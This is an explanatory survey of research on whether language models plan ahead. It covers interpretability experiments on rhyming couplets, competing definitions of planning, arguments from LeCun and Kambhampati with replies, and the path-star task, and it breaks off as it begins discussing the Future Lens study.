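# Evidence from inside neural networks on whether language models plan ahead

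## How language models write, and what would count as planning ahead

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. They write an answer in small pieces, one after another, and the procedure doesn't require any piece to be chosen before its turn. Yet some of what they write looks planned. For example, they may end a line of verse with a word that both rhymes and makes sense, or write "an" when the noun they have yet to write begins with a vowel.

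Such output could arise in two ways. The network may represent the later word while it produces the earlier ones, with that representation influencing them. Or it may choose each word to fit the text so far and find a rhyme only when it reaches the place for one, which researchers call improvisation. It is rarely possible to tell which happened from a finished poem, so since 2023 several groups have looked inside the networks. The best-known finding comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, represents the rhyme word "rabbit" in its internal activity before it begins the line that will end with it. How much such a finding proves depends on how these networks pass information along and on what "planning" is taken to mean.

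### From text to the next token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments; a comma or a line break is usually a token too. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. A program then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Generating text this way, one token at a time with each conditioned on all the tokens before it, is called autoregressive generation. A line of eight tokens takes eight forward passes, and on the next-token-only reading, each pass is used only to predict its own token.

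Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and at every token position it keeps a list of numbers that each layer updates. The list at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states.

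Each layer does two things. An attention step moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of artificial neurons, then transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their result to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a sum, which for layer $\ell$ and position $i$ comes to

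$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + \text{Attn}_{\ell,i} + \text{MLP}_{\ell,i}$$

once one leaves out some rescaling. A hidden state late in the stack is therefore a running total: the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have written. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the hidden state at the last position into scores for the next token.

Attention has several parts, called heads, that work side by side. At each position, a head compares that position with every position up to and including it, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds in a mixture of what those positions hold. The weight that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is

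$$A_{i,j} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the head computes from the hidden states at $i$ and $j$, and the softmax turns raw scores into proportions. In a language model attention runs backward only. No position receives anything from a later one.

### A route from the line break to the rhyme

Suppose a model has just processed the line break after the first line of a couplet. The forward pass at this point has to predict the first word of the second line, but its layers may also write other information into the hidden states, such as a direction that represents words ending in "-ight". Later tokens cannot change those hidden states, because attention only runs backward. At each of the next eight or ten tokens, an attention head can copy the "-ight" information forward, so a computation done once at the line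 break can raise or lower the probability of particular words throughout the second line.

Attention in each layer takes the output of the layer below as its input, so later positions can use what layer 20 writes at the line break only from layer 21 up. The blogger nostalgebraist makes the general point in *information flow in transformers* that when a transformer computes a value, only some later operations can access it. A representation that forms near the top of the stack has few layers left to influence.

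It is fairly uncontroversial that later forward passes use information held in the hidden states of earlier ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, take this as known and dispute only the reason. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, traced a case in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using rhyming couplets. Throughout the second line, two of the model's attention heads attend only to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. These heads make a real difference only at a few positions, mostly towards the end. When the researchers altered the hidden state at the line break to favour another rhyme, the model's preferred next words changed. Copying over just the altered output of those two heads reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the shift in the four couplets they analysed.

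Such a route doesn't prove that the model plans. An attention head could instead retrieve the sound of the first line's last word only when the second rhyme is needed, which would be improvisation. In a deterministic network, the text so far also determines every hidden state, so the hidden states at the line break contain nothing beyond what the text already implies. Sion (2026) makes this point about all research of this kind in *Before the Choice*. The open questions are whether the network works on the later word early and whether anything downstream depends on that work.

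### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that one can decode information about a later word from an earlier hidden state, which is not enough to establish planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier could probably predict the next several numbers from the model's hidden states at "4", yet counting in twos takes no planning. Similarly, in verse, the hidden state at a line break may contain the rhyme sound merely because attention gathers information from the line, and, as Ma and Rui (2026) point out in *Where's the Plan?*, the model need not use that information later.

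A stronger claim is that the representation causes the later word. This is forward planning, and testing for it requires changing the representation and checking whether the model still produces the word. Ma and Rui say that a position and layer has a "planning-compatible representation" if the coming rhyme can be decoded from it much better than from other positions. They call it a "causally active planning site" only if swapping the hidden state there redirects the rhyme. From here on, "planning site" always means the causal kind.

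Backward planning also requires the representation to shape the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference from forward planning with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". Suppose the model has read as far as "Texas". Its hidden state may well contain a representation of "Austin", since the words "capital of Texas" are enough to determine it. If deleting this representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the condition for forward planning is met. But the only word in between is "is", which a model can predict without knowing which city is the capital. Deleting the representation of "Austin" would most likely leave "is" unchanged, in which case the model has not planned backward.

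A model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The article depends on the noun that follows, because "an" is right for "accountant" and wrong for "banker". If deleting the model's representation of "accountant" makes it write "a" instead, that representation influenced the choice of article as well as the noun. Experimenters prefer grammatical agreement and rhyme to simple facts because researchers can detect backward planning only when the intermediate words depend on the goal.

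Look-ahead means working out the consequences of future steps in order to choose the present one. A network that represented two candidate rhymes at once would also have to compute where each leads and let the result influence its choice. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes look-ahead, which follows one sequence of moves into the future, from search, which compares several, and claims only look-ahead for its chess network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the stricter definitions for game-playing agents. It says that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

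Evidence for a weaker claim is not enough to support a stronger one. Sion makes the same point with a slightly different division, requiring separate evidence for future-directed content, the processing that builds it, and that content's causal guidance of the choice.

### What each method can establish

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from hidden states. Ma and Rui train their probes on 1,000 couplets. Each probe multiplies a hidden state by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and converts the result into a probability for each possible rhyme word. A probe that succeeds on new examples shows that the information is present in readable form, but the probe may reach the answer indirectly. In one of Sion's experiments, on models choosing between paths, a probe could in principle identify an unchosen path by recognising the chosen one and ruling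 it out. A failed probe proves even less, because the information may be in another layer or in a form the probe cannot read.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with the one from a run on another input. Experimenters then let the network finish its computation and check whether the output changes. If a hidden state from a poem rhyming on "-ain" switches another poem's rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", the patched location carried the rhyme and the model used it. The test can detect only what differs between the two runs, so Jenner and colleagues paired chess positions that differed by a single small change. To isolate what a strong network does beyond simple pattern matching, they selected changes that affected its output but barely affected a weak network's.

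Steering adds a chosen direction to a hidden state during generation to push the output one way. To get this direction, Maar and colleagues subtract the average hidden state at the end of lines with one rhyme from the average for lines with another, then multiply the difference by 1.5. If steering at one position changes a word many tokens later, something at that position can control the word. It is less certain that the model ordinarily keeps its plan there. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, injected ten randomly chosen features into Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model of the same family, and every one had its effect at the last token of the prompt, right before the output. The position where steering works best may therefore just be the one with the most influence on the output, rather than the place where the model keeps a plan.

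In an ablation experiment, researchers set part of a network's activity to zero to test whether an output depends on it. The output may not change even if the network normally uses that part, because the network may have a second route to the same word. Ablation can also harm the output for reasons unrelated to planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that zeroing random features sometimes hurt performance too, so an ablation result means little without a random comparison.

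For all these interventions, researchers must choose which part of the model's activity to change. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers work with features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that tends to represent one recognisable concept, such as a rhyme sound or the word "accountant". To find features, researchers train an auxiliary network to express the activity as a combination of a few active items from a very long list. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activity itself, while a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that controls a concept may be only one of several ways the network represents it. The list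 may also lack the feature researchers are looking for.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features caused which others, and finally the output, on one prompt. It is the most detailed of these tools and the furthest removed from the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues trace their graphs through a replacement model, which replaces the MLP neurons with 30 million features and reuses the attention weights from the original run. The graphs can therefore show what passed from one position to another, but not why attention went where it did. They treat the graphs as hypotheses, test them by inhibiting or injecting features in the original model, and report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

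### Three published definitions

Studies of planning have reached opposite conclusions about models of similar size. Maar and colleagues report planning in models from one billion parameters (trained numerical weights) upward. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, conclude that Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters, improvises when it completes a couplet. The two studies use different methods and different definitions of planning.

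Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two causal conditions, both of which must hold. First, after an input of $n$ tokens, the model has a representation of a token or concept $t$ that causes it to output $t$ at some position $n+k$, with $k$ greater than 1. Second, the same representation causes the model to output a context that "licenses" $t$, meaning a context $t$ fits into.

Maar and colleagues define the same two terms more loosely. Forward planning is creating representations that encode properties of later goal tokens, and backward planning is using those representations to generate the tokens in between. Only a further term, "successful" planning, requires that the representations contribute causally to the goal tokens and that the intermediate tokens make the goal more likely. They call planning implicit when it occurs in hidden activity and explicit when the model writes it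 out.

Nainani and colleagues turn the idea into two tests of individual features. A feature passes the first, future-token encoding, if a later token, the goal, is among the tokens its direction most promotes when passed through the unembedding. It passes the second, precursor influence, if subtracting it at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one more token before the goal, and removes the goal from the output. A feature that passes both tests counts as planning. One that encodes the goal but acts only just before it counts as improvisation, and one that encodes no later token counts as "neither". Ambiguous cases count as "can't say".

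| | The early representation | The words in between | The goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | must cause the goal, at least two tokens past the input | must become a context that licenses the goal, because of the representation | a token or concept |
| Maar and colleagues | encodes properties of the goal; causes it, if planning is successful | depend on the representation; make the goal likelier, if planning is successful | a word or a family of rhyming words |
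| Nainani and colleagues | must promote the goal token directly | must change when one subtracts the feature, and the goal must vanish | one particular token |

All three stop at backward planning. None requires that the network weigh one continuation against another.

These definitions lead to different classifications of the Austin sentence. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, it shows only forward planning, which falls short of latent planning. Maar and colleagues could similarly describe it as a forward plan without a backward plan. Nainani and colleagues have no label for a partial plan. Their procedure classifies a feature as improvisation if it affects the goal but lacks precursor influence, and the "Austin" feature lacks that influence because subtracting it leaves "is" in place. The label fits poorly, because they describe improvisation as an influence exerted only at the position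 right before the word, and this representation acts one token earlier.

The definitions also disagree about "an accountant", but in the opposite direction. Hanna and Ameisen treat articles as a basic test of planning, and Maar and colleagues count a changed article as backward planning. Taken literally, Nainani and colleagues' precursor influence criterion excludes this case, because "an" is the next token and "accountant" directly follows it, so there is no token in between that could change. This seems to be a mistake in the wording, since they say their criteria apply at any distance of one token or more, but anyone who applied the criterion as written would exclude every article.

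A more serious disagreement concerns intermediate words that change without helping. Suppose an intervention at the line break gives the second line a new rhyme and new wording, but the new wording leads to the new rhyme no better than the old wording did. Nainani and colleagues would count the feature as planning if it passes their encoding test, because they require only that the words change. Maar and colleagues would call this unsuccessful backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen found roughly this situation in couplets by Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and declined to call it backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen's standard is more defensible, because almost any strong disturbance of a hidden state will change some of the words that follow, whether or not it affects a plan.

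The definitions also differ in the kind of goal they accept. A model might fix a rhyme sound at the end of the first line and choose the word later. Maar and colleagues explicitly allow for this, since their goal can be a whole rhyme family, and Hanna and Ameisen's "token or concept" could also cover it. But a feature for the sound "-ayed" may mainly promote word fragments, and if "laid" is not among its top tokens, Nainani and colleagues' encoding test will reject it. Because their test requires commitment to a particular word, it can return "neither" for a model that has settled everything about the rhyme except the word. It also returns "can't say" whenever the goal word already occurs in the prompt, because attention to the earlier occurrence could explain the effect. The other two definitions don't have this exclusion.

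Nainani and colleagues also judge each prediction separately. In an example from Maar and colleagues, steering Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight" changes the line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". If subtracting a "sing" feature at the line break had the same effect, Nainani and colleagues would count the model as planning when it predicts "where" but not when it predicts "Soaring", which stays the same. Hanna and Ameisen, and Maar and colleagues, would judge the line as a whole. A count of planned predictions under one definition is therefore not comparable to a count of planned lines under another.

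## Arguments that next-token models cannot plan, and the replies

Several prominent researchers hold some version of the next-token-only reading and have argued, without looking inside a model, that it cannot contain a plan. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, makes this argument in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. He argues that people plan an answer before they produce it, while a language model will "just spit out one token after the other without planning the answer". Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls the process approximate retrieval, meaning that the model reconstructs a likely completion word by word from what it has absorbed of its training text.

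Calling a model a next-token predictor doesn't commit anyone to the view that it cannot plan. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan as someone who holds the next-token view. Shanahan calls it "an engineering fact" that language models predict the next token, but also finds it noteworthy that this is enough to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) criticizes people who infer directly from this description that there are many things models cannot do. That inference needs another premise, and critics have proposed several.

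### Compounding errors

LeCun's premise is about mistakes. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, draws all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If $e$ is the probability that any given token leaves the smaller tree, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If one token in a hundred goes wrong, the chance that a 500-token answer (about a page) is correct is $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$, or about 1 in 150. With an error rate of one in a thousand, 61 percent of 500-token answers are correct, but fewer than 1 percent of 5,000-token answers are. On his slide, LeCun calls this "not fixable" without a major redesign. He repeated the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

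The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the premises. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever undone. LeCun concedes on the podcast that independence is "a very strong assumption", and the 2025 slide states this assumption explicitly.

The third premise probably matters most. Miranda's alternative is a process with two states, on track and off track, in which a model that has gone wrong has some chance $r$ of recovering at each token. The probability of being on track after $n$ tokens is then

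$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$ as before and $r = 0.1$, this settles at 91 percent and stays there however long the text gets. LeCun's formula gives the chance that the model never made an error, while the other gives the chance that it is on track at the end. The second is the relevant one for a maths problem where only the final answer counts, but it may not be for a legal contract in which every clause has to be right. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to real success rates at different lengths but reports no results.

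People have argued since at least 2023 about whether models can recover from errors. In *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter considers LeCun's argument refuted because models can write out their working and then correct a wrong answer. The probability of error then falls after rising, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow. Another participant replies that the real problem is drift. If a model's probabilities differ from those of human writing by some amount per token, its output becomes exponentially less typical of human writing as it gets longer, and the model ends up continuing text unlike anything in its training data. A further reply is that atypical text can still make sense.

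The exchange also produced a prediction that models should recover from errors best where the training text contains mistakes followed by corrections. Online writing is full of small grammatical slips after which the writer carries on, so models should usually stay grammatical. They should find it harder to recover from errors when writing scientific papers, because published papers leave out the false starts. Some formal work, such as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

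Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the premise of a uniform error rate. They cite a measurement that only about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context, and they propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of key tokens. If 9 percent of tokens are key, a 500-token answer has 45 of them. If those keep the 1 percent error rate and the other tokens are essentially always right, the answer is correct 64 percent of the time, far more often than 0.66 percent. But the success rate still decays exponentially with length if the share of key tokens stays constant. A 5,000-token answer would have 450 key tokens and be correct about 1 percent of the time. To avoid this, Arbuzov and colleagues have to assume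 that $k$ grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. They offer supporting evidence but acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

Even if LeCun's formula were right, we could conclude little from it about planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that compounding errors affect how well a model carries out a plan, and that a model could have learned a good plan and still get one token in a hundred wrong. A program that checked the output and backtracked could recover the plan.

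### A fixed amount of computation per token

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), a position paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, argues that a system that takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". A model runs the same layers for every token, however hard the question, but planning problems have no such limit on the work they need. Rearranging twenty blocks, for example, can take far more search than rearranging three. The paper concludes that a model that must produce its next token after a fixed amount of work cannot be searching for plans in general, and that it probably retrieved any correct plan it gives. LeCun argues similarly on the podcast that a model uses the same amount of computation per token even on a question that has no answer.

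*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with texts of the form "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". A program can easily generate these by choosing two primes, multiplying them and writing the product into the sentence before the factors. A language model given the sentence up to "are" has to produce a factor next, which means factoring the number. Computer scientists generally assume that this is intractable for large enough primes, so the model will fail above a certain size of number.

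So the amount a model can work out before its next token is limited, but the argument doesn't show that it is zero. Finding a word that rhymes with "night" and suits the sentence might take only a few steps. It is also slightly wrong to call the computation per token "constant", because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones and so does more arithmetic as the text grows. The number of layers stays fixed. Information only moves up through the layers, so a model with 32 layers can apply at most 32 in succession before it produces a token, however long the prompt is. That token then becomes input to the first layer, and the next forward pass can build on it with another 32.

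One way around this limit is to have the model write down its intermediate steps. Each written token gives it another forward pass, and LeCun grants that total computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical results showing that transformers can solve a wider class of problems when they write out a chain of thought first. The constant-computation argument is therefore strongest against long plans that a model would have to form entirely in its hidden states.

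### Failures on planning tasks

Critics could also point to models' failures. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite a 2023 study of GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues, who reported failures in arithmetic, summarisation, and writing poems and stories. Valmeekam and colleagues built the PlanBench benchmark around problems from automated planning. One of its domains is Blocksworld, where the model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another.

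GPT-4 did modestly better on planning problems than earlier models, and Kambhampati wanted to know whether it was planning or retrieving from a larger body of text. Mystery Blocksworld makes retrieval less effective by giving the objects and actions unrelated names while keeping the logic the same. A system that planned should do as well on the renamed problems as on the originals. Kambhampati's group came to think that standard language models were unlikely to achieve the kind of reasoning that planning needs.

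In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes a long private chain of reasoning before it answers. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that o1, a "large reasoning model" (LRM), solved 97.8 percent of one set of PlanBench problems, far more than any earlier language model. On Mystery Blocksworld, the average number of reasoning tokens o1-preview used rose with the length of the shortest plan that solved the problem. It therefore spent more computation on harder problems, which LeCun had said language models do not do.

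Longer problems remained difficult for o1 alone, and a follow-up paired it with a verifier, a program that checks each proposed plan and reports its errors back to the model. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that the pair solved 98.2 percent of Blocksworld problems needing plans of twenty or more steps within seven rounds. In one domain, the much smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 97 percent with up to 50 rounds, at a cost of $2.48. These scores are weaker evidence about the model itself because part of the search happens in the verifier loop, outside the model. They also date from 2024, and o1-preview was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, so the early PlanBench failures don't show what current models can do.

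One could reply that such systems are no longer language models in the relevant sense. LeCun's current position, in the published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), is that "there's no search in a pure LLM", and that systems which generate many candidates and select the best are no longer pure. For LeCun, planning also requires a world model, which predicts the result of an imagined action, and an optimisation procedure that finds a sequence of actions leading to a desired state. A model that selected a rhyme at the line break and wrote towards it would plan backward without meeting these requirements. It would still be a counterexample to LeCun's broader claim on the podcast.

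PlanBench scores are weak evidence of whether a model forms hidden plans. The benchmark tests whether a model can output a plan, so a model could fail at stacking blocks and still represent a rhyme word ten tokens before writing it. A high score doesn't establish hidden plans either, since o1 could write a plan down instead of holding it in its hidden states.

### Twenty questions

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one both times, so the chatbot apparently never settled on one.

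This inference is sound but limited. The text up to the last reply is identical each time, and so are the hidden states. If those states represented one object that determined the reply, the model would name that object every time. The variation comes from random sampling among several objects with substantial probability.

This result doesn't show that models never fix anything in advance. A chatbot can play the whole game well without choosing an object, since each answer only has to be consistent with the previous ones. In a couplet, by contrast, a badly chosen start to the second line can make a good rhyme impossible. The result also fits a model that represented a few candidate objects from the beginning and chose its answers to fit them, which would be more than improvisation.

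The test can also only provide evidence against an early choice, not for one. If the program always picks the most likely token, the chatbot will name the same object every time, whether or not it represented that object earlier. If earlier answers have established that the object is a large grey animal with a trunk, repeated replies of "an elephant" are no evidence of an early choice.

### Teacher forcing and the path-star task

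Critics who argue from compounding errors assume that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor, and they focus on what happens when it runs. Bachmann and Nagarajan think this focus is misplaced. Developers train models by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of a correct text from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on tasks that require look-ahead, this method may fail to produce an accurate predictor in the first place.

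Their test case is a path-star graph, in which several arms lead out from one starting node. The model reads the list of edges, the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three arms:

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model receives only the separate edges in random order, for example 2→7, 4→5, 9→1, 4→8, 10→6, 1→3, 4→9, 8→2, 5→10. If the start is 4 and the goal is 7, the correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The easy way to find it is to work backward. The only edge into 7 comes from 2, and the only edge into 2 comes from 8. The start has an edge to 8, so that must be the first step.

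Under teacher forcing, the model can avoid nearly all of this work. It receives "4, 8" when predicting the 2, so it only has to find the edge that begins with 8. It then receives "4, 8, 2" and finds the 7 from the edge that begins with 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat fails only for the first step, because three edges begin with 4. To predict the 8, the model must work out the path, but once it has learned the cheat, predicting the other tokens no longer trains it to do so.

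A single token provides little guidance for learning this task. Suppose that finding the first step takes four operations in a row and that the network could learn any of ten operations at each stage, giving 10,000 combinations. Getting three of the four right still produces an essentially arbitrary node, so the training signal doesn't reward partial progress. Under assumptions of this kind, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning time grows exponentially with path length.

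The researchers trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba (which has a different architecture) on up to 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is about a fifth of the time with five arms. Given a randomly chosen first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

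Two changes to training helped. The first was to write the path from goal to start, which removed the need for look-ahead and let even models trained from scratch learn the task. The second was to replace the correct earlier tokens with uninformative ones, so that the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. Models usually failed to learn this way, but they succeeded on some of the smaller graphs, where they learned the last nodes of the path first and the first node last.

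Frydenlund reproduced the failure with six-layer transformers and then investigated its cause. Training a model to predict only the first step, which left it no way to cheat, also failed. Bachmann and Nagarajan ran the same experiment for the final version of their paper, and both sides now agree that the cheat doesn't obstruct learning directly. They think it uses up the information in the later tokens, leaving only the first token, which isn't enough to learn from. To find out why, Frydenlund changed how the problem was written. The table shows the percentage of 11 training runs, all with teacher forcing, in which the model learned the task.

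| Order of the edges | Position of start and goal | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shuffled | after the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shuffled | before the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| arm by arm | after the graph | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| arm by arm | before the graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Teacher forcing can evidently teach the task in some formats, so it can't be the whole explanation. But the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could find the correct first step without tracing a path. If each arm's edges stay together and in order, that step is always the same distance before the goal in the text (six tokens in the example above), so the model could find the goal, look back that far and copy what is there. Frydenlund also calls this version unsatisfying, because it gives the model more help. With shuffled edges, even an encoder that could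 read the graph in both directions didn't fix the problem, although training on several questions about the same graph improved results for a range of models.

Results on the path-star task show that a model trained with teacher forcing can fail to learn look-ahead even when it would help. How far this failure extends is less clear. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to resolve a plot from the backstory already on the page, but not to invent a backstory with the resolution in mind, though they acknowledge that this is hard to test. Small transformers do learn to find paths through some other kinds of graph, so the failure doesn't extend to all path-finding.

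### An objective does not fix a mechanism

A more general reply to the next-token-only reading is that it confuses what training rewards with how the network works. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) by comparing training with evolution. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Training likewise adjusts a network towards whatever predicts the next token well, which could include a model of the world or a procedure for addition.

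Alexander's example is Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares this with the line width by something like a rotation. The training objective did not specify this method. The example supports the general point better than it supports the claim that models plan, because a line break is itself a next token. It shows that the computation behind one prediction can be elaborate, but it doesn't show that any of that computation concerns later tokens.

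Grzankowski and colleagues give two further arguments. The first is that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but its makers later adapted it into a children's toy. Developers likewise train language models further to answer questions and give advice, so next-token prediction is no longer a model's only function. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* similarly notes that the phrase refers only to the first stage of training. The second argument is that describing models as next-token predictors cannot explain why their abilities differ. Two models may both predict next tokens, but one answers questions about baseball well and is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg, while the other gives good baking advice.

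These are good reasons not to infer a model's abilities from the phrase, but they are not evidence of planning. A model whose function is to give advice could still improvise every sentence.

### How the end of a sentence affects the first word

There is a stronger argument that next-token prediction favours anticipation. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

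$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Cao and Vempala note that a model that gets every next-token probability right also gets the probability of every document right, if we ignore the computation required. Conversely, the correct probability of a first word is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it.

In a hypothetical language, the second line of a couplet can be one of only four sentences. The first line ends in "night" or "gold", and the second has to rhyme with it.

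| Second line | Overall | After "night" | After "gold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon gave light | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| The wind was cold | 0.1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A lamp burned bright | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A fire grew old | 0.3 | 0 | 3/4 |

Overall, half the second lines begin with "The" and half with "A", but the correct probability of "The" is 2/3 after "night" and 1/4 after "gold". Neither "The" nor "A" rhymes with "night" or "gold". Their probabilities change because of words that come three tokens later. A model that always gave "The" and "A" equal probability would have an average loss of 1 bit on the first word, compared with about 0.88 bits for a model with the correct probabilities. Training pushes the network towards the lower loss, so training on the first token alone encourages sensitivity to how the line will end.

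Cao and Vempala prove a much more general result about this pressure. They consider a test that reads a stretch of $k$ tokens and, given the real text that came before, tries to tell whether a person or the model wrote it. If the test succeeds with advantage $a$, making the model less likely to produce whatever the test flags lowers its next-token loss by at least $a^2/4k$ per token. A model whose loss cannot fall further therefore passes every such test up to a certain complexity. They show that the required model size grows only polynomially with $k$ and doesn't depend on the length of the document. The proof is for recurrent networks, an older architecture than the transformer, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at a given size.

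The path-star task shows why that assumption matters. The trained models would fail a simple test of whether their paths end at the goal, so they cannot have reached the lowest possible loss. With three arms, a model that picks the first step at random has an average loss of about 1.6 bits on that token, while a model that works backward from the goal has none. Anticipating the path would have lowered the loss substantially, but the networks still didn't learn to do it. In the factoring example, anticipating later tokens would also lower the loss, but no practical amount of computation would be enough to do it.

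Even a network that responds to the pressure may not do so by planning. In the toy language, it could learn that "The" follows "night" two times in three and "gold" one time in four, which only requires counting neighbouring words. It would then give the first word the right probability without yet representing "light" or "bright", and choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Real language has far too many contexts for a complete table of such frequencies, but a network might get most of the benefit from many rough associations between rhyme sounds and ways of starting a line.

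A second network could represent "light" and "bright" at the line break and use them to choose between "The" and "A", while giving each possible couplet the same probability as the first network does. A researcher could not tell the two apart by changing the prompt or regenerating lines, but could by intervening on their hidden states. Deleting the representation of "light" after a first line ending in "night" would make the second network switch to "A", because "A lamp burned bright" would be the only rhyming line left. The first network would have no such representation to delete.

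## Reading future words from a model's hidden states

A researcher can test whether a network represents "light" before it writes "The moon gave light" by recording the hidden states at the line break and checking whether they predict the rhyme. This doesn't change what the model writes, so a success supports only the weakest claim, that one can decode information about a later word. Studies of this kind have tested predictions from two tokens to several story events ahead. How strongly their results support planning depends mostly on whether something simpler than a plan could produce the same predictions.

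### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, reveals about the tokens beyond the next one. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to lead to "New", and they wanted to know whether they could also recover "York" and "City" from it.

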